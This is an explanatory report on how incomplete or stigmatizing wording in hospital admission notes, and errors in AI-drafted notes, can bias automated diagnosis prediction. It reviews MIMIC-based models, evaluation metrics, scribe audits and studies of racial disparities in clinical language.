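# Bias and missing information in hospital admission notes as a source of wrong automated diagnoses

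## What is an admission note, and how does a program predict a diagnosis from it?

An admission note is the document a clinician writes when a patient enters hospital. It records the complaint that brought the patient in, the history of that complaint, past illnesses, medicines, physical examination findings and some social background. A junior doctor, hospital physician or nurse practitioner usually writes it within hours of the patient's arrival, after talking to the patient and searching the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of the hospital's notes, test results, codes and prescriptions. US federal rules allow 24 hours. Everyone who cares for the patient next relies on the note, and most of them were not present when the patient was interviewed and examined.

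Researchers also use admission notes for diagnosis prediction, in which a program estimates from the information available at admission which diagnoses the hospital will record at discharge. The aim is to prompt doctors under time pressure to consider a condition early, and to help hospitals plan their beds. In research, the program usually has little besides the text of the note. It gets no separate blood results or scans and cannot question the patient. It can at best guess at what the clinician did not write down, and it takes in the clinician's opinions of the patient along with the facts.

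The sections of the note hardly vary from one US hospital to another. Here is an invented example, much shorter than a real one.

> Chief complaint: Shortness of breath.
>
> History of present illness: 58-year-old woman with three days of worsening breathlessness, worse when lying flat. No chest pain. Claims she takes her water pills "most days".
>
> Past medical history: High blood pressure. No outside records available.
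>
> Medications on admission: Furosemide, dose unknown.
>
> Allergies: None known.
>
> Physical exam: Heart rate 104, blood pressure 158/94, oxygen saturation 91% on room air. Crackles at both lung bases. Both ankles swollen.
>
> Family history: Unknown.
>
> Social history: Lives alone. Former smoker. Noncompliant with clinic follow-up.

A doctor would suspect heart failure from the breathlessness when lying flat, the crackles and the swollen ankles. Suppose a clinic across town diagnosed this woman with type 2 diabetes four years ago. The hospital cannot open that clinic's files and she did not mention the diagnosis, so it is missing from the note. "Claims" and "noncompliant" are stigmatizing language, wording that doubts, blames or demeans the patient. Neither word adds a medical finding, and she may have missed her appointments because she had no way of getting there.

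### From a hospital stay to a label

The woman goes home after six days. A trained staff member called a coder then reads her record and assigns diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing and statistics. Ward blood tests have by now revealed the diabetes, so the coder enters three codes from the ninth edition, ICD-9: 428.0 for congestive heart failure, 401.9 for high blood pressure and 250.00 for diabetes. Researchers usually keep only the first three digits, which leaves 428, 401 and 250. This merges close variants of a disease and gives a model more examples of each code.

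These codes become the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to reproduce and that researchers test it against. Each of the 1,266 codes in the list is marked yes or no for the stay, so this patient has three yeses and 1,263 noes. A "no" means only that nobody entered the code, and coders sometimes miss conditions that patients have.

### The standard research task

*Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task that later studies have built on. It uses MIMIC-III, a version of MIMIC, the public, de-identified patient records from one Boston hospital that most research on this subject relies on. MIMIC-III covers intensive care between 2001 and 2012. The task's 48,745 notes come from 37,320 patients and average just under 400 words. Each stay has on average about 11 of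 the 1,266 diagnosis codes. A few codes, such as high blood pressure, appear very often, while many others appear only a handful of times.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The researchers cut each document down to the sections that a clinician would have at admission, which are the eight in the example above. Doctors checked the choice.
2. They put 70% of the notes into a training set, 10% into a set for tuning and 20% into a test set, with no patient in more than one of them.
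3. Software splits each note into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the first 512. Whatever comes later in a long note never reaches the model.
4. A clinical language model, meaning one trained on medical text, converts the tokens into a list of numbers that represents the note. Here the starting point was BioBERT, which had already trained on biomedical research articles.
5. A final layer turns that list into 1,266 probabilities, one for each code. They need not add up to 100%, since a patient can have many diagnoses at once.
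6. During training, the software compares each probability with the label and adjusts the model to narrow the gap.

The usual measure of the gap in the last step is binary cross-entropy. For one code, with predicted probability *p* and label *y* (1 if the coder entered the code, 0 if not), it equals

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

If the model gives the woman a 0.9 probability of heart failure and the code for it is in her record, the loss is about 0.11. If the code is absent, the loss is about 2.30, some twenty times larger, and training pushes the probability down for similar notes. The loss is calculated the same way for a patient without heart failure and a patient whose heart failure nobody coded, so the model learns to predict whether a coder entered the diagnosis.

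Van Aken and colleagues refined their model, CORe, in two ways. Before training it on the codes, they trained it to predict whether two text fragments, one from the admission part of a document and one from the discharge part, belonged to the same patient. Half the pairs were mismatched, and the documents included discharge summaries, case reports and Wikipedia articles on diseases. The researchers hoped the model would learn which symptoms tend to lead to which outcomes. They also trained it to predict the words in each code's official description as well as the code, so that "hypertensive renal disease" would share something with other kidney diseases.

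### What the scores measure

Papers on this subject report a small set of measures, and one invented example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a model gives five patients a probability of heart failure. The two who have the condition score 0.8 and 0.3, and the three who don't score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The two patients with the condition and the three healthy patients form six pairs. The patient at 0.8 outranks all three healthy patients, and the patient at 0.3 outranks two of them, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

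Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a patient. If the hospital flags everyone who scores 0.5 or above, the model flags one of the two sick patients and raises one false alarm, so recall and precision are both 50%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.25, the model flags both sick patients with the same single false alarm, so recall rises to 100% and precision to 67%.

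Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk have the condition. Five patients are too few to judge this. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if 40 of those 100 patients have the condition. It can also be well calibrated across all patients while understating the risk in one group and overstating it in another.

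A counterfactual test changes one detail of a note and checks whether the output changes. If replacing "woman" with "man" in the example, with every other word unchanged, moves the probability of heart failure from 0.6 to 0.45, the patient's sex alone caused the difference. This may not be a fault, because some diseases are more common in one sex. Van Aken and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 notes, but for the risk of dying in hospital rather than for diagnosis. Switching the patient to male raised the predicted risk by 5% on average, which they considered medically sensible. Raising the age from 18 to over 90 increased the risk broadly as it should, but with peaks at certain ages that had no medical reason. They traced the peaks to how many patients of those ages happened to have died in the data.

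### How well the models do

CORe reached a macro-averaged AUROC of 83.54% on diagnosis. A macro-averaged AUROC is the plain mean of the AUROCs for each code, so a disease with ten patients counts as much as one with ten thousand. A simple method based on counting words scored 75.87%, and a general language model with no medical training scored 82.08%. Most of the improvement over word counts came from using a modern language model, and medical training added about a point and a half. When the group retested CORe a year later, it averaged 81.92% over three runs, so a gap of about a point and a half is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

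Most of the coded diseases were already named in the admission text, often because they were chronic, so much of what the models do is closer to reading a diagnosis than to making one. Van Aken and colleagues reported a score of 87.10% for diagnoses that the note mentioned and 82.35% for those it did not. The second score is respectable and means that the model had learned some links between symptoms and diseases. Still, a disease listed in the past medical history is easier to predict, and that help is missing when nobody recorded the patient's history. In the example, the note names high blood pressure, but the model has to infer heart failure, and the only clues to diabetes are the patient's age and blood pressure, which are loosely linked to it.

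A high AUROC can also hide many false alarms when a disease is rare. If a condition affects 100 of 100,000 patients, a model might flag 80 of them along with 10% of everyone else. That model ranks patients fairly well, but it raises 9,990 false alarms to find those 80. The best later result on the same data, reported in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022), shows a similar gap. That paper's model, which compares each note with typical earlier patients, reached a macro AUROC of 87.93%. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that drops as false alarms increase, was only 17.92%.

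### Notes written with hindsight

MIMIC-III had no usable set of admission notes, so the researchers made these 48,745 documents by cutting the admission sections out of discharge summaries, which doctors complete at the end of a stay. By then, the doctor has phoned the clinic, sorted out the medicines and learned which of the patient's complaints mattered. In the invented case, the summary's past medical history would probably list the diabetes, and a model tested on it would get credit for predicting a disease that was already named in the text, even though nobody knew about it at admission.

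Van Aken and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of leakage when predicting death, and had to filter phrases such as "patient deceased" out of the supposed admission sections. Diagnoses are harder to filter, because a disease in the history section may have been known before admission or discovered during the stay. The published scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than a model would achieve on notes written on arrival, which still have gaps. The size of the difference is unknown, because measuring it would require real admission notes for the same patients.

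Records also change over time. In *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024) moved the task to MIMIC-IV, a newer and larger release, and examined how changing documentation standards and the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes affect models trained on the older data.

### Asking a general language model instead

The other way to get a diagnosis from a note is to give the note to a large language model (LLM), a general text-generating model such as GPT or Claude, and ask for one. The LLM doesn't have to be trained on the hospital's records, and it can name any disease, including those too rare to be in a list of 1,266. But it returns text, and a plain list of diagnoses doesn't include the probabilities needed to calculate AUROC or calibration.

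*CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on MIMIC-IV, whose hospital-wide part supplied about 266,000 notes, again cut from discharge summaries. It tested three encoders, which are language models of the BioBERT type that convert text into numbers for a classifier, and 12 LLMs with openly available weights. The team fine-tuned the encoders on the hospital's own codes. Every model had to give 20 diagnoses for each note. The LLMs wrote theirs as short descriptions, and separate software matched each description to the nearest code. The table shows results on the hospital-wide notes for the strongest encoder and two of the better LLMs. "Main diagnosis found" means that the first diagnosis listed for the stay was among the 20.

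| Model | Main diagnosis found | Recall (macro) | Precision (macro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS, fine-tuned encoder | 80.9% | 30.5% | 22.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, note only | 54.1% | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, note only | 51.6% | 27.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with five similar past patients | 53.0% | 25.3% | 15.8% |

The encoder found the main diagnosis clearly more often than the LLMs did. Recall averaged over all codes was low for every model, because most codes are rare and models miss them, though the LLMs did better than the encoders on the rarest codes. Asking an LLM to reason step by step did not consistently improve results, but adding similar earlier patients to the prompt improved precision. When the researchers picked those earlier patients by their true codes, as a deliberate cheat, the share of main diagnoses found rose to 62.6%, still well below the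 encoder's.

It is unclear how much this result reflects diagnostic skill. The encoder had trained on tens of thousands of stays from the same hospital and so had learned its coding habits, while the LLMs had to match those habits without having seen them. The matching software may also have missed some right answers, since only 5% of the descriptions that Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote from the note alone used the official wording of a code. The LLMs date from 2023 and 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since. GPT and Claude were not in the comparison because the data licence kept Grundmann and colleagues from sending notes to commercial services. The result holds for models that a hospital could have run on its own machines at that time.

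The two approaches get their biases from different sources, and for bias this difference matters more than their scores. A fine-tuned encoder learns any unevenness in the codes of the one hospital it was trained on. An LLM that was never trained on those codes does not acquire bias that way, but it brings associations from its much larger training text, and a hospital has little means of inspecting those associations.

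### How far hospitals use such tools

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI connected to the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict inpatients' course or risks. Use was more common among hospitals that belonged to a larger system (86%) than among independent ones (37%). Of the hospitals using such tools, 74% checked at least some of them for bias, and 57% checked all or most. The survey defines predictive AI broadly, including conventional statistical scores computed from vital signs and laboratory values, and does not single out programs that work from the text of a note.

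NYUTron is the closest published system to the research task that has run in a working hospital. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They trained it on 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and connected it to the live EHR, where it processed discharge notes as doctors signed them, in a trial that did not affect care. It predicts readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, refusal of an insurance claim and a summary score of chronic illness, but not diagnosis codes. Its AUROC for readmission was 84.13% on notes from the same period as the training data and 80.2% on later ones. Every deployed model is likewise used on notes written after its training data.

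LLMs have spread faster, mostly for tasks other than diagnosis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had generative AI built into the EHR in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. More used it for paperwork, with 30% using it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes and 28% for summaries of patients' charts. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians used AI daily in a November 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, and that use for clinical questions, such as searching the medical literature, was growing.

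These figures do not show how many hospitals run a MIMIC-type diagnosis predictor on admission notes, but they make it likely that doctors today more often enter a patient's details into a general LLM or work from a summary written by one. In either case, missing information or disparaging language in the note can affect the diagnosis.

### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter at three points between the patient and the decision: the note, the label and the clinician's use of the output.

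The woman's diabetes is missing from her note because two institutions do not share files, and the word "noncompliant" is there because one clinician chose it. For a patient with the same illness but a regular doctor in the hospital's network and a more sympathetic interviewer, the model would have received a fuller and kinder note.

The labels used in training can also be distorted. If the hospital's coders under-recorded heart failure in women like her, a model trained on their codes would give her a lower probability of heart failure for the same symptoms. Testing would not reveal the error, because the same coders produced the test labels.

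A doctor who then sees a low score for heart failure may still order a heart scan because they heard the crackles, or may skip the scan because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong.

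## What do admission notes leave out or distort, and for which patients?

The woman in the example had a diabetes diagnosis that nobody at the hospital knew about, and the clinician who interviewed her wrote "noncompliant" in her social history. Missing information and biased wording are both common in admission notes. Researchers know much more about the wording, because software can search millions of notes for particular words and compare the counts by race or insurance. Finding missing information requires another record of what the note should have contained, such as a recording of the interview, and few hospitals have one.

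### Why facts are missing

Patients who arrive unconscious, confused or on a ventilator, often the sickest, cannot give a history. The clinician then depends on relatives, the ambulance crew and the EHR, and may write only "unable to obtain". *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) describes missing data as particularly common in ordinary intensive care documentation, and all of MIMIC-III comes from intensive care.

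Notes can also be incomplete for patients who can talk but whose records are elsewhere. In *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans (2017) list treatment in several hospitals and lack of time among the reasons notes do not give the full story. They warn that software finding no mention of a disease is not necessarily evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

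Two patients with the same diseases can have past medical histories of very different lengths in their admission notes, depending on how often they have visited the hospital before. If a patient has used one hospital for ten years, the clinician can fill in past illnesses from the file without asking. A recent immigrant, or someone without insurance who has put off seeing a doctor, may have almost nothing on file. This is informative missingness, in which the absence of an entry is related to the patient's health, group or access to care. A model that treats "not mentioned" as "not present" will underestimate the risk of patients with little on file.

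Language is another barrier. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* that more than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English, and that interpreters often drop or alter part of what a patient says. The clinician cannot tell when an interpreter has left out a symptom.

Clinicians also hear facts that they do not write down. Lack of time is the obvious cause. According to *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians face 12 to 13 interruptions an hour and must often search a long record between them. But clinicians also choose what to record, and their choices are uneven. Šuster and colleagues suggest that serious illnesses get fuller documentation because both doctor and patient pay them more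 attention, while information about stigmatized diseases may be held back. They cite a study of clinics that treat weight problems, in which doctors were less likely to recognize obesity in young men, possibly because people tend to see a heavy young man as "stocky".

Social circumstances are the largest gap of this kind. Income, housing, work and transport all affect health, but Šuster and colleagues report that clinical notes rarely mention such factors. The omission is more misleading when the note still records the effects of those circumstances. The note in the example would mislead less if it either explained the missed appointments or didn't mention them.

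There is no good estimate of how often each of these causes leads to a missing diagnosis, or of how the rate differs by race, language or insurance. Notes probably have more gaps for patients who are new to a hospital, speak little English or move between institutions, but this is inferred from how notes are written and has not been measured.

### Copied text

Clinicians typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes, the notes doctors add each day during a stay, according to a 2017 analysis by Wang, Khanna and Najafi cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025). The rest was copied, or imported automatically from other parts of the record. Admission notes may differ, since the clinician has to write down a new complaint, but the past medical history and medication list are the easiest sections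 to carry over from earlier notes.

Copying text from earlier notes saves time and keeps real information in view, but it also repeats mistakes. If an earlier note left out a patient's diabetes, the copy will too, and if it listed a drug the patient has since stopped, the drug stays on the list. A later reader who finds the same statement in six notes, such as that the patient is "noncompliant", may mistake one person's observation for six.

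Patients who read their notes find mistakes in them. Fernández and colleagues (2021) surveyed 22,959 readers of outpatient notes at three US health systems. According to *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of nine studies by Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024), 2,411 of those readers, about one in ten, had felt judged or offended by something in a note. Errors, surprises, labelling and disrespect were among the main reasons. The survey was about offence, so it probably missed many errors that didn't offend the reader.

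### Notes drafted by AI

AI scribes now draft a growing share of notes. The software records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, an LLM turns the transcript into a note, and the doctor edits and signs it. Hospitals also use LLMs to summarize existing notes. Both uses add a step where facts can be lost.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the doctor's notes on 100 randomly chosen adult visits to one San Francisco emergency department and asked it to write a discharge summary from each. Two emergency medicine residents compared every summary with its note.

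- 47% of the summaries omitted clinically relevant information.
- 42% contained statements with no basis in the note.
- 10% misreported something that the note did contain.
- 33% had no error of any kind.

The omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the complaint (10%), the two sections a reader would use to infer an undiagnosed disease. In the example, the crackles and the breathlessness when lying flat are in those sections. GPT-4 left out a heart murmur in one case and the concern about a Tylenol overdose in another. The two worst omissions were a stroke alert and a measurement of eye pressure.

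The 47% figure has limitations. The hospital admitted none of these patients, so none of the documents was an admission note. The summaries had a median of 235 words, against roughly 800 for the originals, so they had to leave things out, and the figure depends heavily on what the reviewers considered relevant. An emergency physician rated the potential harm of the errors at 0.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7. Many of the invented statements arose because GPT-4 filled in words that privacy software had blanked out, which would not happen in a working hospital. The GPT-4 version was from 2023, and later models are far more capable.

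Newer error rates for scribes are lower. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, check 356 drafts of their own clinic notes in the summer of 2024. The physicians found that 18% of the drafts omitted something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented material. They judged that 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as omitting a patient's weight loss and fatigue or wrongly recording that a patient had diabetes. It is less clear whether doctors correct such errors in daily use. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, 14.9% went into the record unchanged.

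*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit so far. The team ran 142 consultations, some recorded with actors as patients and some written for the audit, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Two AI models reviewed each suspected error, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. After this review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

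The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had stated aloud. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital would supply a name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

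Fox and colleagues also showed that such rates depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When they replaced the reviewing model's strict instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Differences in standards probably explain much of the disagreement between earlier audits, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' study. The share of notes with an omission varies much less, at 15.4% in their sample and 18% at Davis. Roughly one scribe-drafted clinic note in six therefore seems to lack something a careful reviewer would expect. No comparable figure exists for admission notes, which cover more ground and must draw on old records as well as a conversation.

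Omissions are also hard to catch afterwards because, unlike doubtful statements, they give a reviewer nothing specific to check against the recording. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit, LLMs used as automatic checkers perform close to chance at spotting omissions.

#### Medicines

AI scribes have particular trouble with medication lists because drug names sound like other words. Dutch cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) that their scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". Scribes do better when they can use video of the medication boxes as well as audio. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that used video of simulated medication interviews got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, 10 of them by omission. In one of the other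 errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known".

#### Patients who speak through an interpreter

Rabotin and colleagues tested whether scribes copy interpreters' errors into their notes. They wrote five scenarios in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, had three Spanish-speaking medical students act them out, and played the recordings to two commercial scribes. The scribes copied 55% and 60% of the errors, including 80% and 100% of the errors in interpreting the patient's words.

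In one scene, the patient mentions not hearing well, and the interpreter leaves it out. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", recording the symptom as absent. In another, the doctor asks about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asks only about the blood. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. A later reader would see a negative answer to a question the patient was never asked. One scribe sometimes picked up information from the original Spanish, such as a child's wheezing that the interpreter had skipped. With 20 scripted errors the percentages are rough, but they fit the concern that scribes will serve patients who speak English with their doctor better than those who don't.

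#### Compared with what doctors write

An error rate for AI drafts means little without one for human notes, and studies comparing AI and human writing conflict. Golchini and colleagues compared GPT-4o's one-sentence patient summaries with emergency physicians' summaries of the same 99 visits. Other emergency physicians, who did not know which were which, rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25). Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues that compared eleven AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Blinded raters in that study scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality.

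Condensing a thick file, which LLMs do well and hurried doctors do badly, is a different task from a scribe's, which is to extract facts from speech. The design of the San Francisco comparison also favoured the LLM, because reviewers judged both summaries against the same packet of old notes that the LLM had received and could not credit a physician for something learned at the bedside. Every patient in the comparison had been in that hospital before, and the packets averaged about 5,600 words. A patient with no earlier admission would have had no packet, so the people most likely to have gaps in their notes gain least from this kind of help.

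### Doubt, blame and maligning

A note can contain every relevant fact and still mislead through its wording. Stigmatizing language mainly takes three forms. It can cast doubt on the patient's honesty, blame the patient for the illness or its poor control, or malign the patient as a liar, an addict or a threat. The pairs in the table are invented but use terms that researchers have searched for.

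| Kind | Stigmatizing wording | More neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Claims she takes her water pills | Takes her water pills most days |
| Doubt | Pain is "unbearable", per patient | Severe pain |
| Blame | Noncompliant with clinic follow-up | Missed three appointments; has no car |
| Blame | Refused diabetic diet | Declined the diabetic diet; cannot tolerate the food |
| Maligning | Drug-seeking | Asks for more pain relief; current dose not working |
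| Maligning | Substance abuser | Has a substance use disorder |

In several rows the neutral version is longer because it includes a reason. "Noncompliant" often appears where a social fact is missing, so a single word can both leave out information and distort the description of the patient. The neutral version can also lose information. Changing "reports taking all her medicines" to "took all her medicines" removes the sign that the information came from the patient and presents it as established.

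### How common is it, and in whose notes?

Four large counts of doubting or stigmatizing language in US health systems differ widely in their results. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) searched admission notes from three hospitals for 13 terms expressing doubt. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) searched a year of admission notes at one Massachusetts medical center for terms from published guidelines on diabetes, substance use and chronic pain. *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (Weiner, Lo and colleagues, 2023) looked for discouraged terms about drug and alcohol use. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (2026) covers a safety-net health system, which treats many poor and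 uninsured patients.

| Count | Notes searched | Notes with a listed term | Who had more of them, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 54,936 admission notes | 71.0% | Black patients, odds 1.21 times those of White patients |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 admission notes | 2.5% | Black patients, 0.67 percentage points more than White patients |
| Weiner and colleagues | 546,309 notes on patients with substance-related diagnoses | 18.4% | Patients with Medicaid or Medicare, about 1.5 times as likely as the commercially insured |
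| *Safety Net* | 15.0 million notes of all kinds | 0.6%; 1.0% of inpatient notes | Homeless patients, odds 2.4 times those of others |

The estimates differ mostly because the studies used different word lists. The 71.0% consists largely of "denies" and "reports", each of which appeared in about 42% of the notes. Medical students learn to write "denies chest pain" for a patient who says they have none, and few doctors who read it will suspect a lie. "Claims", which does express doubt, appeared in 0.27% of notes. The 2.5% figure, by contrast, counts too few uses. Himmelstein and colleagues list 3,478 uses of "abuse" in the notes of patients with substance use disorder but count only 209 of those patients' notes as stigmatizing, so they must have left out most uses of the word. Word lists can also miscount because a word's meaning depends on context. "Resistance" can describe a patient's behavior,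 a bacterium or a stiff joint, as *Identification and analysis of context specific stigmatizing language in clinical notes* points out.

Chen and colleagues, writing in JMIR Medical Informatics, state that stigmatizing language appears in 42.8% to 59.1% of history and physical notes (another name for admission notes), consultation notes and discharge summaries. The range comes from Weiner and colleagues, who looked only at patients with a substance-related diagnosis, so it is not an estimate for hospital patients in general. Chen and colleagues' statement leaves out this restriction. The most common terms in the Weiner study were "abuse" and "substance abuse". *An innovative method to track stigmatizing language in addiction treatment clinical notes*, a summary of the study, adds that the software counted the ready-made heading "substance abuse evaluation" and 635 mentions of Alcoholics Anonymous.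 The 59.1% is a fair figure for how often admission notes on these patients contain a term that guidelines discourage.

#### Differences by race

The comparison between Black and White patients is more reliable than the overall rates because both groups' notes are checked against the same word list. Besides the two counts in the table, Barcelona and colleagues report the results of Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), who studied 40,113 history and physical notes from a Chicago medical center. They trained software to judge whether words such as "refused", "agitated" or "not compliant" were negative in context. Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients of having at least one negative description in their record. The same review covers Beach and colleagues (2021), who examined 9,521 outpatient notes and found more judgment words, more quotation marks suggesting disbelief and more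 hearsay phrasing in the notes of Black patients. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025) studied the birth notes of 18,646 patients in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*. They found that Black patients had 22% higher odds than White patients of having stigmatizing language in their notes, and that Hispanic patients had 10% lower odds of being described in positive terms.

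An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is. If 69% of White patients' admission notes contained a term of doubt, the odds ratio of 1.21 from Lee and colleagues would mean that about 73% of Black patients' notes did. That four-point gap is small for any one patient, but it recurs at every admission. The relative gap is wider for conditions that already carry a stigma. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing diabetes-related terms in 6.9% of the notes of patients with diabetes, and the rate was about two percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients.

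Weiner and colleagues report the main exception. They found that 65% of Black patients and 63% of White patients had at least one stigmatizing note, and the difference disappeared after they adjusted for insurance and other factors. Asian patients had fewer such notes than White patients, and Hispanic patients had fewer than non-Hispanic patients. Clinicians may use this vocabulary so often for patients with substance-related diagnoses that race adds little. Adjusting for insurance can also hide part of a racial difference, since race affects which insurance people have.

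#### Other patients

Stigmatizing language is more common in notes on patients who are homeless, have an addiction or have a long illness. In the safety-net system, 3.1% of all patients had a listed term somewhere in their notes, compared with 15.9% of homeless patients and 15.3% of those with an alcohol or drug use disorder. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (2026) reports stigmatizing language in 62.3% of notes on gender-expansive patients, whose gender identity does not match conventional expectations, and in 25.5% of notes on others. That count includes misgendering, which few other patients encounter, so part of the gap comes from how stigmatizing language was defined.

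This language does not seem to come from only a few writers. Himmelstein and colleagues found that differences between individual writers explained almost none of the variation in its use, although doctors used slightly less of it with each year since medical school. Weiner and colleagues found it in 47% of notes by physician assistants, 26% of notes by physicians and 4% of notes by nurses.

These word counts cannot show whether a word was justified. Some patients do refuse treatment, and recording the refusal may be accurate and useful. If Black patients decline treatment more often, because of cost or because earlier care has given them reason for distrust, part of the difference would reflect what patients did and not the writer's attitude. This explanation is less plausible for words of doubt, since a clinician who writes that a patient "claims" to take her pills has seldom checked whether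 she is telling the truth.

### What the wording does to clinicians who read it

The best evidence that wording changes care comes from experiments with invented patients. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned medical students and doctors in training to read one of two chart notes about a man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain and in the United States mostly affects Black people. The notes gave the same medical facts, but one used stigmatizing language and the other neutral language. Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient and chose less aggressive pain treatment. Because the notes were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to the wording.

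In a randomized study by Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), which Chen and colleagues summarize, clinicians who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to hold the patient personally responsible, and to favor punishment over treatment, than those who read about a person with a "substance use disorder".

Neither experiment measured diagnosis. Sickle cell disease was already on the chart, and the question was how much pain relief to give. Biased notes could plausibly lead to missed diagnoses too, because a clinician who suspects exaggeration has less reason to order a scan, but the experiments did not test this. Participants also read short invented notes instead of meeting patients, who can correct or confirm the impression a note gives.

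Studies of working doctors are closer to practice but provide weaker evidence about cause. In a survey of 655 emergency physicians that Chen and colleagues describe, those who called patients with sickle cell disease "sicklers" were less likely to follow national treatment guidelines. The word itself may not have affected treatment, because doctors who think badly of these patients may both use it and treat them worse.

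*Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Brooks, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing diagnosis. It studied real hospital patients and found that stigmatizing language and diagnostic errors tended to occur together. This could happen in at least three ways. The wording could lead later clinicians to dismiss a symptom. An overworked team could both write carelessly and miss diagnoses. Or the diagnostic error could come first, with the patient growing angry after days without an answer and the note then calling the patient "belligerent".

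Complicated illness could also explain the link between stigmatizing language and diagnostic errors. Patients with several diseases are harder to diagnose, and their notes contain more of this language. In the safety-net system, having two or more chronic conditions multiplied the odds of a stigmatizing term by about ten, more than homelessness or addiction did. Among the patients of Weiner and colleagues, those with 20 or more encounters were 6.6 times as likely to have a stigmatizing note, partly because each extra note is another chance for the word to appear. Patients with such language in their notes therefore tend to be sicker than those without it, and statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences. Wording probably does cause some diagnostic errors, since it affected pain treatment in the experiments, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many.

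## How does missing information become a wrong diagnosis?

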